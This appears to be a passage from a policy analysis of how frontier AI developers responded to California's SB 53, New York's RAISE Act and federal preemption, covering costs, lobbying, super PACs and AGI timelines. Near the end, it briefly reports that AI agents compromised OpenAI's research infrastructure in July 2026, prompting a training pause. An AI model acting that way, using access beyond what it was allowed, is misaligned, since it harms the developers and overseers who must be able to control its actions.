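California was also still building its capacity to check compliance. In February, Hu and Dastin (2026) reported in *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* that the legislature was considering a bill to require the attorney general's office to set up an AI expertise programme.

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out SB 53 and similar laws. Its 13 authors include Cuéllar, who worked on it at Carnegie and is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, and Michael Chen, who now works for the Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' reports. Dean Ball, an adviser to the project, has since joined OpenAI.

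Singer and his colleagues treat some basic questions as unsettled, including how detailed frameworks should be and how the state should sort through information about incidents. The answers will affect the cost, since writing a few pages on each topic takes a developer much less work than explaining the reasoning behind every threshold. They also want California to strengthen outside evaluation and ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents, which would add to developers' work.

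### What companies tell investors

Companies must warn investors about material risks, so their securities filings might show what state AI laws cost them. Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus devotes about 94 of its roughly 300 pages to risks. It warns that a catastrophe involving AI could exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and potentially of "the insurance industry in the aggregate." Such an uninsurable loss would be far larger than any fine or filing cost under SB 53.

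According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), the prospectus also warns that stricter regulation in the United States and other Western countries could let competitors in less regulated places innovate and grow faster. OpenAI made much the same argument against separate state rules in 2025. A prospectus lists what might go wrong, including risks the company has chosen to accept, so the warning is compatible with the company's campaign for SB 53. As Zhou summarises it, the warning covers regulation in general and does not estimate what any state's law would cost.

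Alphabet and Meta are also unlikely to disclose their compliance costs. Each has well over $100 billion in annual revenue, so an extra $5 million in compliance costs would be too small to matter to investors. Their annual reports could list AI regulation as a risk without showing whether SB 53 is expensive to follow.

### Whether open models cost more

Meta might have a special reason to worry, because it has released many of its models for anyone to download. PYMNTS reported that IBM and Meta opposed the original New York bill on the grounds that it would place unworkable burdens on small developers. This argument concerns other companies' costs rather than Meta's own. IBM and Meta founded the AI Alliance, whose letter to New York legislators made a similar case, so PYMNTS may have been describing the group's position.

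SB 53 requires the same documents whether or not a developer publishes a model's weights, but a developer that publishes them has more trouble keeping some of the promises in those documents. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add a filter or withdraw the model when it learns of a new danger. An open developer can't do either to copies that other people have downloaded, and those people can train the safeguards away. If its framework promised to suspend access to a dangerous model, it would break that promise and risk a fine. A careful developer would leave the promise out and test more thoroughly before release, which takes time and may persuade it not to release the weights.

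Incident reporting may be easier for open developers, because they have to report only the incidents they discover and they hear less about copies they don't run. Theft is also not a concern once weights are public. On balance, open release probably makes complying with SB 53 slightly more expensive, mostly because of extra testing and legal advice. It would have raised the cost of complying with New York's June 2025 bill much more, because that bill barred unreasonably risky releases. Cost is therefore a more convincing reason for open developers to have opposed the June bill than to have opposed SB 53 or the final RAISE Act.

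### How far cost explains the positions

The cost of producing documents did not decide where companies stood on SB 53. If it had, developers that already published frameworks would have supported the bill and the others would have resisted it. Anthropic had published a framework and supported the bill, but OpenAI had published similar documents and still asked for terms that would have exempted it, even though it had said that large firms could absorb compliance costs. Google also had a framework and took no public position.

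The cost of differing state rules explains OpenAI's behaviour better. OpenAI asked California to accept commitments made elsewhere, welcomed New York's decision to copy California, and opposed evaluations in Massachusetts that no other state required. But the laws that passed are so alike that following all of them costs OpenAI little more than following the strictest. Its objections make more sense as an attempt to prevent future laws that might differ more.

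Fear of fines and lawsuits would explain the trade associations' requests fairly well, since they wanted lighter penalties, time to correct mistakes and more freedom to withhold information. It may also have influenced OpenAI, which supported the Illinois bill limiting liability for catastrophes. That bill would have reduced a potentially enormous cost. Anthropic opposed it, although the company faces the same kind of risk and told its investors that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

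By 2026 the companies were sometimes asking for rules that would cost them more. Anthropic backed the Massachusetts evaluations, which would take far more staff time than anything in SB 53, and OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of models in training, although it had found similar safeguards costly. Both may have hoped to burden their rivals, but a company that mainly wanted to keep its own costs down would not have supported either measure.

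Cost is therefore a better predictor of which clauses companies and associations tried to change than of whether they wanted a law at all. Better cost figures should come from Illinois, where large developers will have to start paying for audits in 2028.

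## Federal preemption and the money spent on it

All the main developers say they would rather follow one federal standard than a different law in each state, so support for federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, can't by itself explain why they responded so differently to SB 53 and the RAISE Act. They disagree about whether states should be allowed to legislate until Congress does, and whether a federal law should be at least as strict as the state laws it replaces.

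A federal law can set a minimum that states may exceed, or a uniform rule that overrides stricter state laws. Suppose Congress gave developers seven days to report a critical safety incident. If that were a minimum, it would shorten California's 15-day deadline and leave New York's 72-hour deadline in place. If it were a uniform rule, it would also lengthen New York's deadline to seven days. Congress could also forbid state rules without writing any of its own, as the House of Representatives voted to do in 2025.

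### The moratorium and the executive order

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The ban came with no federal safety rules. At the time, SB 53 did not yet contain its transparency duties and New York had not passed RAISE, but the ban would have stopped both states from enforcing these laws until it expired.

Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, tied the Senate's version of the ban to federal broadband money. A late compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn would have cut the ban to five years, but Blackburn withdrew her support, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz voted for removal once the compromise collapsed. House Republican leaders tried again in the autumn, seeking to attach preemption to the annual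 defence bill, but gave up in early December.

On 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed RAISE, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order relied on indirect pressure. Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. Agencies were to look for ways to withhold federal money from states that kept such laws. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a bill overriding state AI laws, with exceptions for child safety, data centres and a state's own use of AI.

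A draft of the order that leaked in November had criticised SB 53 as burdensome and speculative, but the order Trump signed instead used a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination as its example. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a federal proposal in July 2026 cited the Colorado law even though the state had already repealed it.

Six months after the order, states were increasingly regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), and Illinois had just passed its audit law.

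In court, the administration sided with xAI against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make sexualised "nudified" images of people. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the Justice Department filed a statement of interest in August 2026, a filing that lets the federal government give its view in a case between other parties. A federal judge nevertheless refused to block the ban. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* quotes his finding that the balance of equities "weighs heavily in favor of the state", which has an interest in protecting the public from such images.

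That ruling offers little guidance on SB 53. The harm from nudified images is immediate and easy to show, while California would have to defend documentation requirements about catastrophes that haven't happened. The Justice Department does not appear to have sued over SB 53 or RAISE, so no court has tested the administration's arguments against either law.

### Trading state laws for federal ones

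The White House published its legislative framework on 20 March 2026, asking Congress to override state laws that unduly burden AI. It argued that states should not regulate how companies develop models, because development crosses state lines and affects national security. It also said states should not penalise a developer when someone else uses its model unlawfully. States would keep their general laws against fraud and other harms, and control over zoning and their own use of AI.

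SB 53 and RAISE would clearly have been preempted, because they regulate how developers manage risk. The framework proposed little to replace them. It opposed a new federal AI regulator and included no equivalent of the published frameworks or incident reports that the states require.

The politics changed in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes the shift as remarkable and most visible among Trump administration officials. For months they had dismissed AI's national security risks and engaged with the subject mainly by trying to preempt state safety laws.

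By June the White House was offering Congress a package of other measures in return for preemption. Stan reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (2026) that the package included the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act and federal age verification. Free speech groups objected to the package. None of the three measures deals with catastrophic risk, so California would have given up SB 53 in return for protection against different harms.

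A bipartisan House draft came closer to exchanging state rules for comparable federal ones. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act in early June. It would impose federal duties on frontier developers and override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the override could reach all three state frontier laws. In *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum considered the frontier provisions the most important part of the draft for many developers, though the draft also covered workforce training, cybersecurity and international standards.

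Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but judged that its sweeping preemption made it harmful overall. Even if the draft improved on SB 53's rules for frontier developers, it could leave the public worse off by removing state laws on other subjects without replacing them.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks collecting comments and introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, describes duties that increase with the developer's size and include model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. The bill would cover companies based on how much they invest in AI research and development,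 whereas California's law uses revenue.

Under the bill, the largest developers would report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, according to a statement published by Capitol Releases. In return, the bill would create a uniform national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting of catastrophic risk.

The FRONTIER Act is stricter than SB 53 and RAISE in requiring audits. But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* points out that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation, whereas SB 53 protects certain employees who do. Whether the bill is "at least as strict" as the state laws depends on how one weighs these provisions.

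A uniform standard would also limit what states could do next. New York's office probably could no longer add reporting duties under RAISE, and the frequent outside evaluations that the Massachusetts Senate approved would be at risk. A state that accepted the exchange because the federal rules were better in 2026 might regret it if it wanted to respond to a new danger in 2028.

The new bill won over several critics of the June draft, at least partly. In reactions collected by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, called it "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" and praised its narrower preemption. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, also supported it. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor, said the bill was "not perfect" but that Congress needed something that could pass.

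The FRONTIER Act did not move quickly. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

### The Senate talks and the position in December 2026

Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were negotiating a tougher bill that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The bill would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court. In exchange, the bill would override state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed these terms from Reuters, which cited two Senate aides, a lobbyist in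 the talks and another person familiar with them. The senators had not published the bill's text.

A power to block releases would go far beyond SB 53 and even beyond New York's June 2025 bill, which left enforcement to the attorney general and the courts. This is the clearest sign that a federal law need not be weaker than the state laws it replaces. But the negotiators had not agreed on how much power the government should have or who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test and verify their models.

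The talks soon faltered. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, raised concerns in public, according to Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026). By the end of September, Cruz and Klobuchar were both saying the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold for *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that a committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck", the weeks between the November election and the new Congress. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity bills.

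As of early December 2026, Congress has not overridden SB 53 or RAISE, and no federal law imposes similar duties on frontier developers. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list running to August, includes only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which deals with intimate images published without consent. The FRONTIER Act and other pending bills will expire if they do not pass before this Congress ends in January.

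Democrats will then control Congress, and Broadband Breakfast's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) reports their argument that AI's rapid growth demands action. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026), the Colorado Democrat asked his party's leaders for a "day-one plan" covering third-party evaluation, hacking and biological risks, and clear rules to hold companies accountable. He also suggested a select committee on AI and a possible ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors by themselves. He did not mention preemption. Such a Congress looks unlikely to ban state laws with nothing in return. But a Democrat was helping to negotiate the Senate's exchange, so the party's victory doesn't rule out preemption as part of a stricter law.

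### What the companies want from Congress

Anthropic opposed the moratorium while the Senate was considering it. In a June 2025 New York Times essay, Amodei argued that without a federal plan, it would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy. That objection would not apply to a good federal law that overrode the states.

A month later Anthropic published its own proposal for such rules. The largest developers would have to publish a framework for managing severe risks and a system card for each model, and lying about compliance would be illegal. Anthropic suggested covering companies with around $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in research and capital spending. It offered the plan for federal or state use, which made it easy for the company to endorse SB 53 two months later.

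Anthropic stated its terms more explicitly in February 2026, when it announced a donation to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. One of the policies it cited as a reason for the donation was opposing preemption of state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards. A federal copy of SB 53 would presumably not meet that condition, even though it would give Anthropic most of what the company had asked Congress for in 2025.

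In March 2025, **OpenAI** proposed a voluntary partnership between developers and the federal government in its suggestions for the administration's AI Action Plan. Companies that joined would get relief from state AI laws. OpenAI complained that states were considering 781 AI bills. The proposal resembled its later request to Newsom for deemed compliance, except that Congress or the administration would have granted the exemption nationwide.

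By 2026 OpenAI was promoting reverse federalism, in which states adopt matching rules and Congress then writes them into federal law. Federal preemption usually starts with Congress, which sets a rule that overrides state laws. OpenAI still wanted a single standard, but it no longer treated state laws mainly as an obstacle to one. The change was easier once New York had copied most of California's text and OpenAI faced two similar laws instead of hundreds of different ones.

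In September 2026 Lehane called for mandatory national rules based on what models can do, including common testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting. The rules would apply only to the few well-funded laboratories with the most capable systems. He urged Congress to act before it adjourned, and wrote that until it acted, states should "fill the vacuum and raise the bar". His support for state legislation in the meantime was nearly the opposite of what OpenAI wanted in March 2025.

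Lehane was less clear about what should happen to the state laws afterwards. He did not ask Congress to override them, and the "national baseline" he described could be a minimum or a maximum. He expected OpenAI to support any bill that "materially raises the safety bar". The FRONTIER Act might meet that standard by adding audits to what California requires, while preventing Massachusetts from requiring more. OpenAI's opposition to the Massachusetts evaluations suggests it would accept this outcome, but the company has not said so.

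**Google** asked the administration in March 2025 to support federal preemption of state laws on frontier models. It said little in public about what the federal rules should contain, and there is no sign that its support for preemption depended on how strict those rules would be.

There is less evidence about **Microsoft and Meta**. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass the ten-year moratorium. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the lobbying, so it is weaker evidence than Google's own submission. That same month, Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, publicly criticised the moratorium and argued that guidance and regulation can help a technology advance. His remarks show disagreement inside the company, not its official position.

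**Andreessen Horowitz** does not develop frontier models but invests in many companies that use or build AI. It wants Congress to regulate how models are developed and states to punish harmful uses of them. Under this division, New York could prosecute someone who used a model to commit fraud, but could not tell the developer how to manage risk. The firm also argues that a state law that reaches far beyond the state's borders may violate the Constitution, which gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between states.

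In a set of proposals from December 2025, Andreessen Horowitz accepted some federal transparency rules, such as disclosing who built a model and what it is for. SB 53 requires roughly this much of smaller frontier developers but far more of large ones, so the firm would let a lighter federal law replace the state ones.

| | May states regulate frontier developers until Congress acts? | Must the federal law be at least as strict? |
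|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes, and stronger |
| OpenAI | Wanted exemptions in 2025; yes in 2026 | Wants strong federal rules, but has not made them a condition |
| Google | Asked for preemption in 2025 | No public condition known |
| Meta | Reportedly lobbied for the moratorium | No public condition known |
| Microsoft | Reportedly lobbied for the moratorium | No public condition known |
| Andreessen Horowitz | No, only harmful uses | No |

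### The super PACs

Several of these companies and investors also put money into elections. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise unlimited sums from people and companies and spend them for or against candidates, as long as it doesn't coordinate with a campaign. It must disclose its donors. Public First Action is a non-profit that works with affiliated super PACs. Non-profits of its kind can generally keep their donors secret.

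| Group | Main known donors | Amount | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen Horowitz; Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | Over $100 million committed at its launch in August 2025; $125 million raised that year, by its own account | National AI rules instead of a patchwork of state laws |
| Meta's super PACs | Meta | $65 million planned, as The New York Times reported in February 2026, including $20 million for California | Electing state politicians friendly to the AI industry |
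| Public First Action | Anthropic | $20 million from Anthropic, announced in February 2026 | AI safeguards, and no preemption without stronger federal ones |

The amounts are not directly comparable. Money committed or raised may not be spent, and money spent may go to races unrelated to state AI laws. Anthropic's $20 million is one donor's gift to a group that also sought money from others, while the Leading the Future total combines contributions from all its donors.

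In August 2025, Meta set up a California committee called Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California. Brian Rice, Meta's vice-president for public policy, said at the time that Sacramento's regulatory environment could stifle innovation and block progress in AI. He was talking about California regulation in general, though SB 53 was then before the legislature. A month later, after SB 53 had been signed, Meta called it a positive step.

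Meta gave more money than Anthropic, but Anthropic gave more relative to its revenue, so Meta's larger sum doesn't necessarily mean that it cares more. Anthropic's $20 million was about 0.3% of the $7 billion in annualized revenue that Amodei had reported in October 2025. Meta's $65 million was less than 0.07% of its annual revenue.

Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, lead Public First. Carson is also president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which criticised the FRONTIER Act's preemption. That criticism should be judged by the bill's text, but it comes from a participant in the dispute.

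### The campaign against Alex Bores

In November 2025, Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly and was seeking the Democratic nomination for a congressional seat in Manhattan. The group's leaders said that bills like RAISE would hold back American AI. Hochul had not yet decided whether to sign the bill, and other state legislators could see that sponsoring one like it might make them targets too.

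Much of the advertising was about Bores's past job at Palantir rather than AI regulation. Think Big, the Leading the Future affiliate that supports and opposes Democrats, attacked him for having worked at the data company, whose customers include the federal immigration authorities. Bores said he had left because of Palantir's work for those authorities. Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir, was among Leading the Future's donors, so the donors are unlikely to have objected to the company itself. The ads were designed to put off Democratic voters in Manhattan, who were more likely to be angry about immigration raids than about rules for reporting AI incidents.

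By February 2026, Leading the Future had spent about $1.1 million on ads against Bores. A super PAC tied to Public First Action then announced $450,000 in support of him, so money from Anthropic's side of the argument was competing with money from Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman in the same House primary. Bores used the attacks in his campaign, presenting himself as the candidate AI investors feared.

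The primary on 23 June 2026 was a poor test of opinion on RAISE, because the field was crowded and included Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, and Jack Schlossberg, President Kennedy's grandson. Voters who had seen only the Palantir ads might not have known that the dispute was about AI regulation.

### What the spending can and cannot show

Meta and Anthropic spent company money and explained why, which is good evidence of the general direction each wanted policy to take. Anthropic's donation is unusually informative because the company published its condition on preemption. But neither donation shows what the company thought of a particular clause in SB 53 or RAISE.

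Brockman has described his donations as personal, although he has also connected them with OpenAI's mission. His political views are relevant because, as OpenAI's co-founder and president, he has great influence over its decisions. But in December 2025 OpenAI welcomed the amended RAISE Act while a super PAC he funded was campaigning against the law's sponsor. The super PAC's position was therefore a poor guide to OpenAI's stated view of the signed law.

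A more suspicious reading of the same facts is also possible: a company can benefit from praising a law in public while its leaders pay to discourage the next one. Showing that OpenAI did this would require evidence that the company directed or coordinated the donations, and the amounts alone are not enough. Andreessen Horowitz is easier to judge because the firm itself gave money and its published policy matches Leading the Future's aim.

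Donors to a super PAC also don't approve every ad. A donor might support Leading the Future for its stance on a national standard but dislike its decision to target Bores.

### How far the wish for a federal rule explains the positions

OpenAI's behaviour in 2025 fits this explanation well, but its request in August 2026 for a stronger SB 53 fits less well.

Anthropic says it wants a federal rule too, but it supported SB 53 and the much stricter Massachusetts proposal. In 2025 the two companies differed over what they would accept while waiting for Congress to act.

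Negotiations in Congress could divide the companies further. If the FRONTIER Act or a bill like the Senate draft returns in 2027, each company will have to say whether it would give up the state laws in exchange for it. A company that mainly wants uniform rules should accept a weak federal law, while one that mainly wants strong rules should reject it.

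## Whether expected timelines explain the positions

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted a federal law, but only Anthropic was content for California to legislate while Congress delayed. The two companies may have had different timelines, meaning beliefs about how soon AI will match or exceed people at most important work. A company that expects this in two years, and thinks Congress needs three to pass a law, has good reason to accept a flawed state law now, while one that expects it in twenty years can wait for a better law. If timelines explain the positions, the companies with the shortest timelines should have supported SB 53 and the RAISE Act most strongly.

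The same belief can also be a reason to oppose state laws. If such powerful AI is two years off, the country that builds it first may gain a lasting advantage, and the United States could lose its lead over China through a few months of delay. A company that reasons this way should oppose state laws more strongly the shorter its timeline.

### What the companies' leaders predicted

Dario Amodei gave the earliest dates. In a statement Anthropic published after the Paris AI summit in February 2025, he predicted "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explains the phrase as machines that have Nobel-level ability in many fields and can build things autonomously.

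Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used more dramatic language but committed himself to less. In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, he wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. His predictions for specific years were milder, with systems that produce novel insights likely to arrive in 2026 and robots able to do real-world tasks possibly following in 2027. Asked that October when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, he called the term "hugely overloaded" and instead gave the goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*.

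Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was more cautious. Fortune (2025) reported in June that he thought AGI possible in the next five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. In a July interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Demis Hassabis*), he put the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 50%. Mark Zuckerberg gave no date. In a letter the same month, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote only that superintelligence is "now in sight" and that Meta's systems have begun to improve themselves slowly.

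| Company and leader | Public forecast in 2025 | Company's position on SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Dario Amodei | "Country of geniuses" possibly by 2026 or 2027, almost certainly by 2030 (February) | Endorsed it |
| OpenAI, Sam Altman | Superintelligence close (June); goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 (October) | Asked for terms that would have exempted it; welcomed one clause after the signing |
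| Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis | AGI possible in five to ten years (June); about 50% by 2030 (July) | No public position |
| Meta, Mark Zuckerberg | Superintelligence "now in sight", no date (July) | Not registered; praised it after the signing |
| xAI, Elon Musk | No dated forecast established | No public position known |

The lack of a forecast for xAI matters little here, because the company was silent on SB 53 and so had no stated position for a forecast to explain. Fortune (2026) reported comments by Musk and Altman about the "singularity", but those date from July 2026, ten months after Newsom signed the bill.

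Altman's forecast of 2028 is for an automated researcher, while Amodei's of 2026 or 2027 is for AI that surpasses people more broadly. The first could exist well before the second, so the forecasts may be further apart than they look. Both are also public statements by people who raise money on the promise of the technology, and their companies' lobbyists may work from quite different assumptions.

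### Where timelines came up in the debates

Legislators were given some of these predictions. In its September 2025 analysis of SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that companies were racing to build AGI and that "the finish line may not be far away". It cited Altman as saying in 2024 that AGI could be "a few thousand days" away, and added that Amodei thought it might be sooner. Altman's essay was actually about superintelligence, which is a higher bar. His phrase is also vague enough to fit most predictions, since two thousand days from the essay's date is March 2030 and five thousand is June 2038.

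The committee offered little evidence for the claim about Amodei. Its footnote cites a website's collection of chief executives' predictions and *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, had registered in support of the bill. The committee also noted that some experts doubted AGI was imminent or even attainable. It based the case for SB 53 on the "evidence dilemma", the risk of acting either too early or too late, rather than on any date.

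Anthropic used timelines more directly than the other companies did. Amodei wrote in his June 2025 essay against the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, quoted by Quartz, that AI could "change the world, fundamentally, within two years" and that in ten years "all bets are off". The ban's length was central to his argument. A ban starting in 2025 would have lasted until 2035, five years past the latest date he considered likely for a country of geniuses. Even the five-year version that senators briefly discussed would have run until 2030.

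The Paris statement had already connected the forecast to disclosure. It started from the claim that "time is short" and then said governments needed to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans. By contrast, Anthropic gave no date when it endorsed SB 53. Its remark that AI advances "won't wait for consensus in Washington" is an argument about timelines, but it depends only on AI moving faster than Congress, which people with very different forecasts could accept.

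OpenAI did not argue from timelines in its August 2025 letter to Newsom. Lehane mentioned people who "will shape the Intelligence Age" without saying when that age would begin. The letter is weak evidence that OpenAI was reasoning from a forecast. Its comparison with the Space Race and warning about Chinese competitors are consistent with believing that a short timeline makes speed more urgent, but a company that expected decades of ordinary commercial rivalry with China could have written the same paragraph.

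Google and Meta do not appear to have publicly cited AGI timelines in the debates over either law. The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet did not cite them either in their September 2025 letter, as the committee printed it. Their objections do not depend on when AGI arrives, and they did not argue that catastrophic risks were too remote to justify a law.

A year later OpenAI was making an argument much like Anthropic's. In September 2026 Lehane described a "closing window" to put safeguards in place before AI outpaced the institutions that govern it, and warned that "the greater risk now is waiting too long".

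### Whether forecasts predict positions

Taken alone, the 2025 table offers the hypothesis some support. Amodei gave the earliest dates and his company was the only one to endorse the bill, while Hassabis gave the latest and Google stayed silent. But only three of the five leaders gave dates, and silence is hard to classify as a position. Altman also does not fit the hypothesis well, because he wrote that superintelligence was close and his 2028 goal falls inside Amodei's range, yet OpenAI asked California for an exemption.

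The moratorium is a better test, because it also covers the period in Google's forecast. Hassabis's range for the arrival of AGI is 2030 to 2035, and the proposed ban on state laws ran until 2035. A company that accepted his range and thought that timelines justified state laws should have opposed the ban, or at least asked for a shorter one. Google was instead reportedly among the companies lobbying for the ban.

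Comparing each company with itself over time removes some of the other differences between them, such as size and political style.

| Company | How the forecast changed | How the position changed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From 2026 or 2027 (February 2025) to "a year or two" more of progress (June 2026) | From disclosure laws to a government power to block releases |
| OpenAI | Automated researcher by March 2028, in both October 2025 and September 2026 | From seeking an exemption to asking for a stronger SB 53 |
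| Google | From five to ten years (June 2025) to four years or sooner (May 2026) | From silence on SB 53 to reported opposition to the Massachusetts evaluations |

Anthropic and OpenAI changed their positions the most, but their expected timelines barely changed. Google's timeline shortened the most. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reported that Hassabis said humanity stood in the "foothills of the singularity" and had only a few years left to prepare for AGI. Four months later, according to The Information, Google sided with OpenAI against the strictest state proposal then under consideration. Hassabis may have had no part in the decision. Still, if shorter timelines reliably made companies want state rules, Google should have become more supportive of them.

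Timelines play a smaller part than expected in Anthropic's own account of its change. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that the company had long suspected AI would transform policy within a few years. But in 2023 and 2024 it could not tell exactly what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have imposed useless duties and missed the real risks. It therefore chose transparency, to "preserve optionality" and gather evidence for later rules. He added that such measures had "felt like all that was possible", which suggests political calculation as well.

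Amodei attributed the change to new evidence of danger. Anthropic's Mythos model had shown that AI could threaten critical infrastructure and the financial system, and he expected biological risks to follow soon. His expected date for a country of geniuses had, if anything, moved about a year later since Paris. Anthropic's earlier history fits this account. In July 2024 the company thought serious misuse might be one to three years away. It wanted some law because of that short timeline, but it still declined to support SB 1047 as written.

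OpenAI's date is a goal, so the company could become more confident of reaching it without changing it, and that seems to have happened. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had built an automated "research intern" on schedule, able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were getting 3.1 working days of effort from AI agents for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, described a "strong expectation", based on internal results, that progress could continue at this speed until AI systems were improving themselves.

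Growing confidence might therefore explain OpenAI's new attitude better than any change in its expected timelines, but the effect of that confidence can't be separated from the effects of the Hugging Face incident and the political pressure that followed. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. A training pause followed (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). The worrying test results for OpenAI's Astra model came on 7 August, and the request to strengthen SB 53 followed two weeks later.

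### Short timelines and the race with China

One difficulty with the argument that short timelines favour speed is that people who accept it often want rules too. In the Paris statement, Amodei based two demands on one forecast. The first was that democracies stay ahead of authoritarian countries in AI, partly by controlling the supply of chips. The second was that governments deal with the technology's security risks, including by making companies' safety plans transparent.

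Similarly, Pachocki thought the strongest reason to train much smarter models quickly was to build defences against dangerous AI made by others. But he called racing forward whatever the consequences "absurd" once one took the stakes seriously, and he wanted governments or independent auditors to enforce safety standards that developers must meet before continuing.

Whether these aims conflict depends on how much a law slows a company down. SB 53 mostly requires documents that the leading developers already produce, so a company can support it and still want to beat China. A power to block releases creates a much sharper conflict. A developer that expects a decisive race within two years can't tell from that forecast whether delaying a model would be worse than releasing an unsafe one.

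### Why supporting disclosure reveals little about a forecast

Someone who expects transformative AI in three years might support SB 53 because a simple law can take effect in time and incident reports could give some warning. Someone who expects it in thirty years might support the same law because it produces evidence for better rules later. A person who thinks AGI will never arrive could still want to know how companies test models that might help make a weapon.

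The bill's supporters were about as varied. Besides the AI Futures Project, the committee's register includes an ironworkers' council, the Parents Television and Media Council and the University of California. They probably didn't all agree on when AI would overtake people, and they didn't need to agree on that to support the bill.

A rough calculation shows why cheap rules attract such a wide coalition. The figures are invented. Suppose a catastrophe would cause $10 billion in damage, and a disclosure law would prevent one catastrophe in ten at a total cost to developers of $20 million a year. The law is worth having if

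annual chance of catastrophe × 10% × $10 billion > $20 million,

which is true whenever the chance is above 2%. Now suppose that compulsory testing would prevent two catastrophes in ten but cost $400 million a year. The same sum then requires a chance above 20%. A person who supports the disclosure law has revealed only that they put the risk above 2% a year, and they might hold that view because of today's models, without expecting any great advance. Support for the testing rule reveals a good deal more.

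The calculation is more complicated for companies because they consider their own interests as well as the public's. A developer that already discloses its tests would have to do little more to comply with a disclosure law, and supporting one may improve its reputation. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 would make commercial sense even if Amodei privately expected AGI in 2050. OpenAI's request for an exemption would also make sense if the company expected AGI the following year and thought federal testers were better qualified to deal with it.

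### What would reveal more

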